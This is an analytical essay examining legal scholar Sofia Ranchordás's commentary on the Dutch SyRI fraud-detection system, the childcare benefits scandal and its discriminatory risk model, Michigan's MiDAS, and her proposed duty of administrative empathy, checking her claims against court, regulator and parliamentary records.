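# Sofia Ranchordás on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and welfare fraud algorithms

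## Dutch welfare fraud controls and Ranchordás's criticism of SyRI, to early 2020

Sofia Ranchordás is a professor of administrative law at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and was previously professor of European and comparative public law at the University of Groningen. Ranchordás works on public law and technology, studying what happens to citizens' rights when authorities move their services and decisions into digital systems, and who gets left out.

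Since 2020 Ranchordás has written repeatedly about two separate Dutch cases. One is SyRI (System Risk Indication), a Ministry of Social Affairs system that linked data from several government bodies to flag people at high risk of benefit fraud, until a court stopped it in 2020. The other is the childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire), in which the tax authorities wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their childcare benefits back in full. The tax authorities policed childcare benefit themselves, partly with a self-learning risk-classification model that picked out applications for manual checks.

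### The childcare benefit and its recovery rule

Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit towards the cost of registered childcare. The tax authorities pay it monthly in advance, based on the parent's estimate of their income, the hours of care and the hourly price. The benefit covers a larger share of the cost for parents with lower incomes, and parents pay the rest. They must report changes, such as a pay rise or fewer hours of care. After the year ends, the authorities compare the estimate with the real figures and settle the difference, so repayments are common even when parents are honest.

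The harm came from how the authorities calculated the repayment when part of the paperwork or part of the money was missing. Section 26 of the General Act on Income-Dependent Schemes made a parent liable for the full amount of any recovery. The authorities combined this with a requirement that parents prove they had paid the full cost of care, including their own share. On this reading, a parent who could not prove the last part of the payment had no right to any benefit for that year. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

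For example, a family might have childcare costs of €10,000 a year (the figures are illustrative). The benefit covers 90 percent, so the authorities advance €9,000 and the parents owe the childcare provider €1,000. If the parents pay only €800, or pay the last €200 in cash and lose the receipt, they can prove only €9,800 of costs. Under a proportional rule, the authorities would set the benefit at 90 percent of that, €8,820, and ask for €180 back. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they set the benefit at zero and asked for €9,000 back. The same mistake three years in a row meant a debt of €27,000 for a household that had qualified for a high benefit because its income was low.

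The main events up to the government's resignation were these:

- **2013:** After news reports about Bulgarian gangs that had defrauded the benefit system, the government stepped up fraud control and the tax authorities set up a special anti-fraud team.
- **2014:** The tax authorities stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven.
- **August 2017:** The National Ombudsman condemned the treatment of these families and called for compensation.
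- **2018–2019:** Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws uncovered the wider pattern.
- **October 2019:** The highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule.
- **December 2019:** Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible for the tax authorities, resigned.
- **17 December 2020:** A parliamentary committee published its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice").
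- **15 January 2021:** The government resigned.

The committee concluded that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law in administering the benefit. In its response, the government called the affair a black page in the history of Dutch government, as the cabinet recalled when it answered a later inquiry.

The number of victims is still uncertain. By early 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 parents, out of nearly 70,000 who had applied. The final number should be somewhat higher, since officials finished nearly all the remaining individual assessments only in the second half of that year, according to the government's progress letter, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), on 1848.nl. But in June 2026 the newspaper NRC, relying on seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that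 the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, each of whom received €30,000 or more. Senior officials and ministers had ignored internal warnings, and help for the real victims slowed down as a result. The ministry is not asking for the money back, as Hart van Nederland reported in *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If NRC's sources are right, the official count is roughly double the real number of victims, which would be around 20,000 families.

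Compensation is also running late. Parents whose losses exceed the standard payment can tell their story to SGH, a foundation that uses it to calculate a sum, or itemise their losses on a government web portal. Four in five choose SGH, which is slower. SGH closes about 300 cases a month but needs to close at least 675 for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The total cost may also rise. On 25 November 2026 the Hague District Court published a ruling that the State is liable for harm to one victim's children. A week later, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling in parliament, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

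### How SyRI worked

Most of what the public knows about SyRI comes from the judgment that ended it, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). From 2003, before the name SyRI was in use, municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax authorities worked together in regional "intervention teams", and they soon began to link files. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Parliament gave this work a statutory basis from January 2014 in section 65 of the SUWI Act, the law that organises the agencies for work and income. A decree later that year supplied the details.

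A SyRI project started when two or more public bodies formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs to apply the system. They had to state their aim, the data they would supply and the risk indicators they wanted to use. The decree allowed seventeen categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, civic integration duties and whether a person had health insurance. The court said it was hard to imagine personal data outside the list.

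The Inlichtingenbureau (Benefits Intelligence Agency), a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities, then merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It ran the coded records against a risk model. Each indicator carried points, with less likely indicators carrying more, and a score above a fixed threshold counted as a potential hit. The government gave a few examples of what might score points: two people who claim benefits from separate addresses but live together, or someone on social assistance with a savings account that the tax authorities know about but the municipality does not. The agency decoded only the hits and passed them to the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate. Analysts there removed false positives and decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister issued a risk report for those cases.

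A risk report was not evidence of fraud and could not by itself justify a sanction. State Secretary Tamara van Ark stressed this in answers to a member of parliament for the green left party GroenLinks, published as Buitenweg and Van Ark (2018), *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks) aan de Ministers van Sociale Zaken*. The report allowed a municipality or agency to open an investigation with its ordinary powers, and only the findings of that investigation could support a penalty, which the citizen could appeal. The report could still be kept in a register for up to two years, and the police and prosecutors could request it. Nobody had to tell the person concerned, who would find out if an investigation followed or if they asked.

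Between 2008 and 2014 the intervention teams used SyRI or its forerunners in 22 projects. Once the legislation was in place, they launched only five more: one in Eindhoven, one in Capelle aan den IJssel, two in Rotterdam and one in Haarlem. The State confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, reports that Rotterdam and several other municipalities gave up the system in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

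### The column of January 2020

Three weeks before the judgment, Ranchordás (2020) wrote in *Public Law and Technology*, a column for the blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, that SyRI had not been particularly effective at detecting fraud. Ranchordás added that it had greatly increased the stigma of poverty and welfare because it had mainly targeted low-income neighbourhoods and minorities.

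That takes up part of one paragraph in the column, which is mostly about private companies. Ranchordás thought legal scholars were right to worry about opaque algorithms but had largely overlooked how much fraud detection governments were outsourcing. IBM had built the London borough of Camden a residents' index that matched records to verify identities and detect fraud. Totta Data Lab and Ynformed sold similar services to Dutch municipalities.

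The column links to a much longer paper, *Outsourcing the Welfare State* (2020), which Ranchordás wrote with Ymre Schuurmans, a professor of administrative law at Leiden. They distinguish three roles for private parties: informants who tip off the authorities, detectives who gather evidence, and firms that supply the software. They report that a Swiss accident insurer receives about 1,700 tips a year, and that many tips come from neighbours and former partners, often out of malice. They also cite British research which found that in simple cases investigators tended to look for whatever would confirm the tip. SyRI, they write, at least had "a relatively clear public legal framework", unlike the private arrangements. A court soon found that framework seriously deficient, but the comparison still holds. Campaigners could ask a judge to set aside the SyRI legislation as a whole, whereas a contract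 with a detective agency tends to reach a judge only when somebody disputes a particular benefit decision.

Ranchordás asks in the column whether detecting and punishing fraud by highly intrusive technical means is an "inherently governmental task", a function that the state should not delegate without a specific legal framework. The argument for saying yes is that welfare investigations affect fundamental rights and that a contractor's interests differ from the public's. A private investigator might not look for evidence that clears the suspect, and a software firm might not correct for historical data in which a minority is over-represented. Ranchordás concedes that the concept is vague and that some regard the divide between public and private as outdated, and leaves the question open.

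Some Dutch public bodies hired private investigators on performance contracts that paid them only if they found fraud. This gave the investigators an incentive to find it, and Ranchordás adds a legal objection. Because the contract created no clear relationship with the state until fraud turned up, the investigators did not count as state actors while they gathered evidence, so in practice they could go beyond the legal limits that bind officials. Dutch administrative courts refused to give effect to such contracts because they violated due process and the equality of arms between citizen and state. Ranchordás and Schuurmans cite a 2014 ruling of the highest court in social security cases. This is the best-supported criticism in the column, since judges had already accepted it.

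As a remedy, Ranchordás proposes a double proportionality test. Before hiring anyone, a public body should ask whether outsourcing the investigation is necessary and suitable, and what risks it brings. It should then weigh the need for extra private agents to gather evidence against the privacy of the people they will watch. European human rights law already requires something close to the second step, so the first is the main addition. That first step fits a little awkwardly with a principle that Ranchordás quotes with approval from the legal scholar Catherine Donnelly, that controls should depend on the nature of a power and not on who holds it. The justification for an extra test for private parties therefore has to be their incentives, and the column's evidence on these is uneven. Ranchordás cites court cases about detectives, but for technology firms names companies and services without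 giving an instance in which a firm's commercial interest distorted the result.

### Whether SyRI found fraud

Ranchordás gave no figures in the column for her claim that SyRI had produced poor results. The official record is thin and mostly concerns Capelle aan den IJssel, but it supports her claim.

According to a widely circulated figure, investigators in Capelle examined 113 cases and found nothing wrong in 62. State Secretary Van Ark's 2018 answers show that another collaboration, not SyRI, had selected those files. SyRI itself had produced 137 risk reports in Capelle, which led to 41 addresses for the project team. In Buitenweg and Van Ark (2019), *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks) aan de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken*, Van Ark said the reports had played no part in the investigations, because fields in the linked data had been wrong. Two months later, in Buitenweg and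 Van Ark (2020), under the same title, Van Ark confirmed that, as far as anyone could trace, the reports had not led to any investigations. A draft of the project's final report had given a different reason, that the signals mostly contained information that the agencies already had or that was out of date. The final version left this passage out, and Van Ark could not find out why.

In Capelle, then, SyRI led to no fraud findings because nobody acted on its output, not because it failed a test. For the system as a whole, "not particularly effective" was, if anything, mild. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) note in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* that Dutch media had reported no case of fraud discovered through SyRI. Van Ark also told parliament in April 2020, in a letter that the Tweede Kamer published as *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken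 en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), that the instrument had not proved itself efficient and effective, and gave this as one of the government's reasons not to appeal against the judgment.

### The ruling of 5 February 2020

A coalition of civil society groups had sued the State in March 2018, with the support of the trade union federation FNV. The Hague District Court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The article allows a state to interfere only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to the aim.

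The court sided with the State on SyRI's aim. It agreed that fraud undermines solidarity in the welfare system, that the sums were large, and that the government should use new technology against it. The claimants had argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results, but the court answered that Article 8 does not require a state to establish beforehand that an instrument works. Ranchordás's complaint about effectiveness, though accurate, was therefore irrelevant in this case.

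The State lost on proportionality, mainly because of secrecy. It had refused to disclose the risk model and the indicators, arguing that citizens would adapt their behaviour. It assured the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree, not a self-learning system, but the court could not check this or see how the Inspectorate had validated the model. The court reasoned that a person with a risk report could hardly contest it without knowing what had produced it, and that people whose data had gone through the system without a hit could not know whether the authorities had used the data properly. It also found that, because SyRI ran only in problem districts and on large amounts of data, it might make links based on bias, for instance against people with low incomes or an immigrant background. Without insight into the model, no one could tell whether the safeguards neutralised that risk. The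 human check at the Inspectorate did not remedy this, because the way analysts made the final selection was also secret.

The court also objected that each participating body judged for itself whether its own data were necessary, and that no independent party reviewed the whole combination in advance. It found the safeguards insufficient given how much data the law allowed, and declared that section 65 of the SUWI Act and the accompanying chapter of the decree had no binding effect.

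The judgment is narrower than its reputation suggests. The court left in place section 64, under which public bodies exchange data to combat fraud, and said that using risk profiles does not in itself violate Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It found a risk of discrimination but did not find that SyRI had discriminated. It did not decide whether a risk report is an automated decision of the kind that European data protection law restricts, and it did not order the State to publish the risk model or destroy the data. Appelman and colleagues also question the court's reasoning. They argue that it read principles from EU data protection law into Article 8 without properly explaining why it could, although the Convention has its own court and case law. They warn too that arguing over what to call the technology can distract from its effects on people. The government accepted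 the ruling, stopped SyRI and immediately announced that it wanted to develop a successor. Appelman and colleagues considered the legislation proposed afterwards arguably more invasive.

The result was mixed for Ranchordás. The court considered the system's opacity and the proportionality of the surveillance. It shared the concern about poor neighbourhoods, but only as a risk, and did not confirm that SyRI had increased stigma. It had almost nothing to decide on outsourcing, because public bodies ran SyRI. The closest issue was a complaint that the Inlichtingenbureau processed personal data without a proper agreement, which the court dismissed, partly because the claimants no longer had a separate interest in the point. The court did not settle two questions Ranchordás had raised, whether fraud detection is an inherently governmental task and whether hiring private investigators needs its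 own proportionality test.

Ranchordás also discusses the childcare case in this early work, in a single passage of her article with Schuurmans. Citing a May 2019 report in Trouw, they write that the tax authorities had tampered with evidence to cancel the benefits of parents with dual nationality and a non-Western background, and that most of these parents turned out to be entitled to the money. They present the case as an example of political pressure to combat fraud and do not mention an algorithm in the passage.

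## How Ranchordás explained the childcare benefits scandal, 2020 to 2022

Between September 2020 and February 2022 Ranchordás explained the scandal three times, and each time gave algorithms a larger share of the blame.

In *Bureaucracy and Vulnerability in the (Digital) Administrative State*, a column of 9 September 2020, Ranchordás wrote that the affair "cannot be blamed on technology as such" and called it a classic case of human bias, made worse by incompetence, a lack of values and pressure to meet performance indicators. Authorities under that pressure tend to pick the "low-hanging fruit", meaning cases that bring in money with little effort. Parents who cannot easily prove the authorities wrong are among the easiest cases to pursue.

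The following year Ranchordás and Luisa Scarcella, a researcher at the University of Antwerp's centre for digital taxation, published *Automated Government for Vulnerable Citizens*, a long article on American and Dutch examples. They attribute the scandal to bureaucracy, technology and unequal power acting together, and see technology mostly as making older problems worse. The procedures were too complex for many parents, and automated systems sorted people into categories designed for the average citizen. A parent accused of fraud also had far fewer means than the state to establish what had happened.

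Ranchordás wrote in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (Duke Law Journal, 2022) that 26,000 families were "mistakenly labeled as fraudsters by sets of algorithms". She still criticises the strict legislation and the courts later in the article, but anyone who read only the introduction would think the scandal was about software.

New evidence explains only part of this change. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), which enforces privacy law, had completed its investigation on 16 July 2020, almost eight weeks before the column. Its report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, had already established that the tax authorities used a self-learning model with a discriminatory indicator. Ranchordás does not mention the report in the column, and writes that, as far as the public knew, "mutant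 algorithms" were not to blame. The main new inquiry between the column and the 2021 article was parliamentary, and the House of Representatives of the States General published its report in English as *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). The committee mainly blamed lawmakers, the tax authorities and the courts. Ranchordás therefore put more emphasis on algorithms just as parliament was stressing other causes.

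### How the risk-classification model worked

The Data Protection Authority describes the model's operation as follows:

1. From 2013 the tax authorities trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. The training produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare.
3. The model applied the scorecard to new applications and to changes in existing ones, and gave each a risk score between 0 and 1. An application needed points on several indicators to score high.
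4. The riskiest applications went to officials for a manual check. One employee said that this meant the 100 highest scores in a month. The tax authorities said that they checked, in principle, everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that.
5. The official looked at the data that the parent had entered or contacted the parent, but could not see which indicators had produced the score. In the meantime the authorities could hold back the payment and ask for documents. If the official approved the application, the parent received the money, including any arrears.

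The score determined who faced a check, but it did not establish that a parent had committed fraud or owed money. An official judged the documents, and the size of any debt depended on the all-or-nothing recovery rule. The director of the benefits department told the regulator that the model was meant to spare parents large repayments by catching errors before the money was paid out.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Lacking it raised the score, but not enough to produce a high score on its own. The tax authorities said they had used this indicator since 2013, but the regulator could confirm it only from March 2016, because nobody had documented the earlier training. The authorities dropped it in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. Nationality has some legal relevance, since a foreign parent's right to the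 benefit depends on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence and only separated Dutch applicants from everyone else. The regulator concluded that the authorities could have used a less intrusive method, and that the indicator was discriminatory because it had no objective justification.

Ranchordás and Scarcella get the outline right, but some of their sourcing is poor. They write that officials "rarely corrected" the model's results, which would be automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without checking it. Their footnote does not support this claim, because it is about the tax authorities' admission that they had singled out at least 11,000 parents for inspection because of their ethnic origin or dual nationality. The regulator, in its account of the manual check, gives no figure for how often officials cleared an application. The claim is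 still plausible, since officials could not see the reasons for a score.

Ranchordás and Scarcella cite a Guardian story for their description of how the model flagged people. The story is about the court ruling on SyRI, a separate system, so it is not evidence of how the tax authorities scored benefit applications. The regulator's report does support their description, except that the model had several dozen indicators, not "a dozen".

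### How parents became suspects

Most of what Ranchordás says about the treatment of parents does not depend on an algorithm, and it is well supported. Ranchordás and Scarcella report that a missing signature or a single missing payment of €200 could cost a family a whole year's benefit. The parliamentary committee likewise found that the slightest administrative error was enough. Officials were also quick to conclude that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence. That parent could not get a personal repayment plan and had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, which would be €1,125 a month for the family with a €27,000 debt in the earlier example. If parents could not pay, the authorities could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

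Parents also had to prove their innocence without knowing what they were supposed to prove. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes how the tax authorities asked for more evidence but often refused to say which information they considered false or which documents were missing. If the model had selected the case, the official handling it could not have explained why.

Ranchordás adds that many victims lacked the digital skills to deal with the system. The evidence for this is weaker. A second parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that digitisation and budget cuts had reduced the help available to people who struggled with forms, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). This supports her general point, but nobody seems to have established how many victims got into trouble because they could not use a website.

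#### Selective enforcement

In the 2021 article, Ranchordás and Scarcella develop the "low-hanging fruit" argument by drawing on the tax scholar Rita de la Feria, who argues that after the financial crisis of 2008–2009, governments focused more on limiting the revenue they lost to fraud than on combating fraud itself. Organised fraud is expensive to prove, while errors by ordinary claimants are cheap to find, especially with software. Agencies that must meet numerical targets therefore have a reason to pursue ordinary claimants. The main example is the US tax agency, which audited people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers at a rate of 1.4 percent, close to the 1.6 percent for the highest earners. The agency explained that it could automate the tax credit audits and do them cheaply.

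American audit rates are weak evidence about the Netherlands. The House of Representatives of the States General published better evidence, which Ranchordás and Scarcella do not use for this argument. In 2013 the finance ministry arranged €25 million for extra checks on benefits, and the benefits department had to earn the sum back every year by reducing incorrect awards. Its managers ran the department on this basis until 2019.

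In late 2013, the Ministry of Social Affairs started its own project to force bad childminding agencies out of business. One of its methods was to stop the benefits of parents whose records contained errors, so that the agencies would lose their income. The parents were easier to reach than the agencies the ministry was targeting. This method required no algorithm and closely fits Ranchordás's argument.

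The recovery rule made the effect worse for poor families, whose higher benefits became higher debts. These families could suffer most without officials deliberately targeting them.

#### The courts

In the column, Ranchordás points out that Dutch administrative judges are supposed to compensate for the inequality between a citizen and the state. They did not do so in the childcare cases. The tax authorities had sought court approval for their hard line in order to set a precedent, and for years they got it. The parliamentary committee concluded that the judges had helped to maintain a ruthless application of the law that went beyond what the law required. It was particularly struck that they had set aside the general principles of good governance, which should protect people in such cases.

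The judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, changed course on 23 October 2019. It did not wait for parliament to amend the statute, which suggests that it could have ruled differently earlier. Ranchordás and Scarcella report that the division later admitted that the judicial system had failed the families, had trusted the authorities too much and had paid too little attention to the difference between the law and its enforcement. They also report that the division's president promised a review. They give no reference for either claim, though their account fits the committee's findings.

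They also claim, less accurately, that the courts "systematically delayed and ignored" the families' appeals. The committee blames the tax authorities for the long delays in handling objections. It faults the judges for ruling for the state on too strict a reading of the law. This is arguably worse than delay, since parents whose cases the judges had heard and rejected had nowhere else to go.

### Dual nationality and surnames

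According to Ranchordás and Scarcella, the parliamentary committee recognised in its report that the algorithm systematically identified certain parents with dual citizenship and foreign-sounding surnames as high-risk. They take this as a sign of institutional racism. But the committee did not investigate this itself, as its terms of reference excluded risk profiles that used nationality. It referred readers to the Data Protection Authority and repeated the authority's finding about the Dutch nationality indicator.

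The Data Protection Authority contradicts the claim about dual nationality. It examined the model's scorecards from March 2016 to April 2019 and found no indicator for a second nationality. For example, the model treated a parent with Dutch and Moroccan nationality only as Dutch. Neither the Authority nor the committee mentions surnames when describing the model.

The tax authorities did use second nationalities, but in investigations led by people. When their anti-fraud team received a tip about a childcare organisation, officials requested data on the parents involved, including any second nationality. Sometimes they requested data on many more people. In January 2014, officials requested data on every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality, after colleagues had found that 120 to 150 people had made false tax deductions for gifts, linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. The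 result included 6,047 people who had applied for childcare benefit. The regulator could not find out why a suspicion about at most 150 people had led to such a large search. The tax authorities said that they had not investigated the Ghanaian applicants further, but the regulator could not confirm this.

A month later two citizen numbers from an old fraud case became active again, and officials requested the data of all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the second half of 2013. They classed 246 of them as risky. The regulator judged both searches discriminatory and applied a stricter test than it had to the model, because each singled out one nationality.

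The accusation of discrimination is therefore sound, but Ranchordás and Scarcella attribute to the algorithm something that officials did themselves. If the authorities selected any of the 11,000 parents because of a second nationality, they must have found those parents by some means other than the model's nationality indicator.

The Duke article has a similar problem. Ranchordás writes that algorithms took no account of people's needs and vulnerabilities, and that neither did the officials who trusted the results. She cites page 7 of the parliamentary report, where the committee criticises lawmakers, ministries and judges but does not mention algorithms. She also writes that algorithmic systems identified the immigrant backgrounds of more than half of the families, and cites pages 10 and 11, where the committee explains that risk profiles fell outside its remit.

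### How far the algorithm was to blame

There appears to be no published count of the victims whom the model selected. The employee said that officials received the 100 highest scores each month. By that account, the model would have selected at most 8,400 applications from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, some of which were surely correct. Even if every one had ended in a wrongful recovery, they would account for less than half of the roughly 20,000 families in the lowest current estimate of victims. But the number could be much higher if officials checked every application scoring above 0.8, as the tax authorities said.

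The timing also suggests that the model was not the main cause. According to the committee, the tax authorities were already stopping the benefits of whole groups of parents, and reducing benefits to zero after small errors, before they introduced the model in 2013. Later group investigations, including the one in Eindhoven, began with tips about childcare organisations. The tax authorities told the regulator that they never used the model to choose these cases, although they occasionally looked up the parents' risk scores for extra information. This is their own account, but it is consistent with the regulator's description of how the investigations started.

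It is also impossible to say how many families suffered from the recovery rule alone. The categories overlap because the rule applied to parents regardless of how the authorities had found them. A parent selected by the model could lose everything over a missing receipt, and so could a parent whose childminder had attracted suspicion.

Official inquiries have mostly stressed law and politics. The 2020 committee noted that when the benefit law was drafted in 2004, the government rejected a hardship clause because the benefits department had to work like a machine and exceptions would disrupt it. The 2024 inquiry found that politicians and the press had created hype about fraud, as reported in Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

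Some academics give the technology a larger role. A case summary from the University of Antwerp lists legal, political and socio-economic causes but says the main groups of victims resulted from the use of algorithms. It suggests that officials' habit of targeting foreigners entered the training data and that the model reproduced it. That could well have happened, though the regulator's account of the training does not mention it. The summary also states that parents flagged by the model lost their benefits without any human review, which conflicts with the regulator's description of the manual check.

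Amnesty International puts the model's discriminatory design at the centre of the scandal. A good argument for this, whatever the number of victims, is that every applicant without Dutch nationality ran a higher risk of a delayed payment and a demand for proof, for no valid reason, even if they never had to repay anything. Amnesty also stresses that parents, journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not obtain meaningful information about the model. At first, neither could the regulator. In July 2017 the tax authorities told it that they did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, and the director of the benefits department did not admit until April 2019 that their statements had been wrong or incomplete. Given this secrecy, the lack of a count of victims is poor evidence that the model did little harm.

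In November 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, called the case an example of how unlawful processing with an algorithm had violated the right to non-discrimination, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

Discrimination in selecting parents for checks does not explain why a check could ruin them. The families in the group investigations would have faced the same debts even without the model. In the earlier example, a parent whom the model had unfairly selected would have owed €180 instead of €9,000 if the all-or-nothing rule had not applied. Ranchordás's explanation of the financial ruin was closer to the evidence in the 2020 column than in the Duke article, although the column should have mentioned the model.

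## The remedy proposed in 2022: empathy as a duty of public authorities

Most of the Duke article is about a remedy. Ranchordás argues that authorities should have a legal duty of empathy when they automate their services and decisions. The argument runs as follows:

1. People make mistakes, especially on tax returns and benefit applications, where the language is complex and the deadlines are short.
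2. Officials who dealt with the public could sometimes overlook a first mistake.
3. An automated system applies the rule regardless of a person's circumstances, so this leniency disappears.
4. The people who make the most mistakes often have the most to lose. Many are ill, poor or elderly, or struggle with reading or computers.

The law should therefore oblige authorities to do what once depended on the goodwill of individual officials.

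The claim that officials used to be forgiving is the weakest part of this argument, at least for the Netherlands. The government refused to include a hardship clause when it designed the childcare benefit, and officials were cutting benefits to zero over small errors before they had the risk-classification model. These parents therefore had no leniency for automation to take away. Ranchordás partly concedes this at the end of the article, noting that human decision-makers can also be inflexible and unwilling to listen.

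Ranchordás follows the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who argues that anyone can become vulnerable when their circumstances worsen. Governments tend to treat only people with proven disabilities as vulnerable, but someone who has just lost a partner may also miss a letter. They design digital services for independent adults who cope easily with new technology, although 7 percent of Americans did not use the internet in 2021.

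### What the duty means

Ranchordás defines administrative empathy as a duty of public authorities to gather several perspectives on citizens' needs and to keep contact with citizens meaningful and inclusive. Officials have to work out how a situation looks to the person in it, but they do not have to feel anything themselves. Ranchordás treats this perspective-taking as a skill that people can practise.

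An American case in the article shows how this can work in law. A mentally ill veteran of the Korean War missed a 120-day appeal deadline by fifteen days. In *Henderson v. Shinseki* (2011), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that courts need not enforce the deadline rigidly, because doing so would clash with a benefits scheme meant to help veterans. The justices could reach this result without pitying the man, by comparing the purpose of the scheme with what a rigid deadline would do to the people it served.

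### Before a decision

Under the proposal, authorities should first ask whether to automate a service at all, and weigh harms such as discrimination when they decide. Ranchordás thinks policy on poverty needs a human approach with minimal automation, because poverty has too many causes to fit into categories. When a decision could change someone's life, that person should get more than an automated email, for instance a telephone line that offers real help, though citizens would not gain a right to speak to an official every time. People who cannot use the digital service should have an offline alternative.

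Ranchordás also argues that authorities should design their services for people with different skills. Her main example is Estonia, which has digitised all its government services. Estonian institutions may not ask people for information that is already in a government database. Parents of a newborn do not apply for benefits, but receive a proposal that they only have to confirm. This automation spares them an application form on which they could make mistakes. Ranchordás warns that a larger and more diverse country could not easily copy the Estonian system. Copying it for the Dutch childcare benefit would pose another problem, because the benefit depends on parents' forecasts of their income and childcare hours, which no database contains.

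The French example, a government website, is more modest. It lists common mistakes people make when they move house, have a child or lose a relative, and offers checklists in simple language. Ranchordás acknowledges that it reaches only people who are already online.

### After a decision

Authorities would have a duty to forgive a citizen's mistake if exceptional circumstances, such as severe illness or extreme poverty, explain it. They could excuse a missed deadline, allow more time to find evidence or hold another hearing. They could also reverse the burden of proof, so that they have to prove what their automated systems detected. Courts would have a similar duty under narrower conditions.

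Ranchordás cites a Dutch ruling of 22 January 2020 as a sign that judges are becoming more lenient. The authorities had published a residential building permit online under an inconspicuous tab called "Other Information", where those affected did not notice it. The Council of State accepted that special circumstances can sometimes excuse people who use government portals and miss the deadline for an appeal. The precedent is narrow because the portal had contributed to the mistake, whereas Ranchordás also wants authorities to excuse people whose illness or poverty the authorities did not cause. The European Court of Human Rights was less sympathetic in a 2021 case against the Netherlands, finding the shift to digital notices proportionate because so many people have internet access.

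France went further in 2018 and gave citizens a right to make a mistake, which covers first-time mistakes made in good faith. Ranchordás notes that little is known abroad about how this right works in practice, and that it may offer less protection than it seems to. A family that made the same error three years in a row, like the one with the €27,000 debt in the earlier example, might get relief only for the first year.

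### MiDAS and the human in the loop

The article's second scandal, in Michigan, fits Ranchordás's argument better than the Dutch one. The state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to ensure that only eligible people received payments, and soon used it to find fraud. The agency eliminated more than 400 jobs and detected five times as many fraud cases as before.

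MiDAS did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest errors. It sent people multiple-choice questionnaires that did not explain why they were under suspicion, and the wording led some to admit to fraud by accident. Many notices went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked, so the 30-day appeal period had often ended before they learned of the accusation. The agency charged penalties of four times the disputed sum and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. According to a federal appeals court ruling that Ranchordás cites, the agency left more than 90 percent of calls to its help line unanswered.

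About 34,000 of the accusations were false. Ranchordás reports an error rate of 93 percent when nobody reviewed the system's findings and 44 percent when somebody did, but doesn't say how many cases either figure covers. A footnote gives a different rate for decisions without human involvement, 85 percent of 40,195 cases between October 2013 and September 2015. This figure is safer because the number of cases is known, and the resulting total of about 34,000 matches the number of false accusations.

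Ranchordás concludes that it is not enough to have a human in the loop, meaning an official who reviews or completes a decision prepared by an automated system. Reviewers in Michigan often trusted the system. The error rate was about half as high when they were involved, though the agency may have given them different kinds of cases. Even so, 44 percent of the accusations in their cases were wrong, which makes their review a poor safeguard. Dutch officials were further handicapped because they could not see why the model had flagged a parent and the all-or-nothing recovery rule left them little room for leniency.

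MiDAS could accuse and penalise people by itself, while the Dutch model only selected applications for officials to check. In a favourable review of the article on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, the reviewer misses this important difference and presents both scandals as examples of decisions made "without the mediation of a human decision-maker". Ranchordás encourages that misreading by blaming algorithms for the Dutch scandal in her introduction.

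### What would have helped a parent with one missing signature

Suppose a parent's childcare contract lacks one signature, but the care took place and the parent paid for it in full. Before October 2019, the missing signature could cost the family the whole year's benefit, which was €9,000 in the earlier example.

| Measure | Would the parent have kept the benefit? |
|---|---|
| No automated selection | Only if nothing else had led officials to check the parent |
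| A form that points out missing signatures | Yes, the parent would have signed in time |
| A call from an official | Probably, if the official named the problem and accepted a late signature |
| An offline alternative | Only if trouble with the website had caused the mistake |
| More time for evidence | Only if the parent knew what was missing |
| Another hearing | Only if the official explained the problem or could overlook it |
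| A reversed burden of proof | Probably, if it covered the missing signature |
| Forgiveness | Yes, if the law allowed it |

The simplest measures would have helped parents most. The tax authorities often refused to tell them which documents were missing, so a clear form or a phone call could have let them keep the benefit without any change to the recovery rule.

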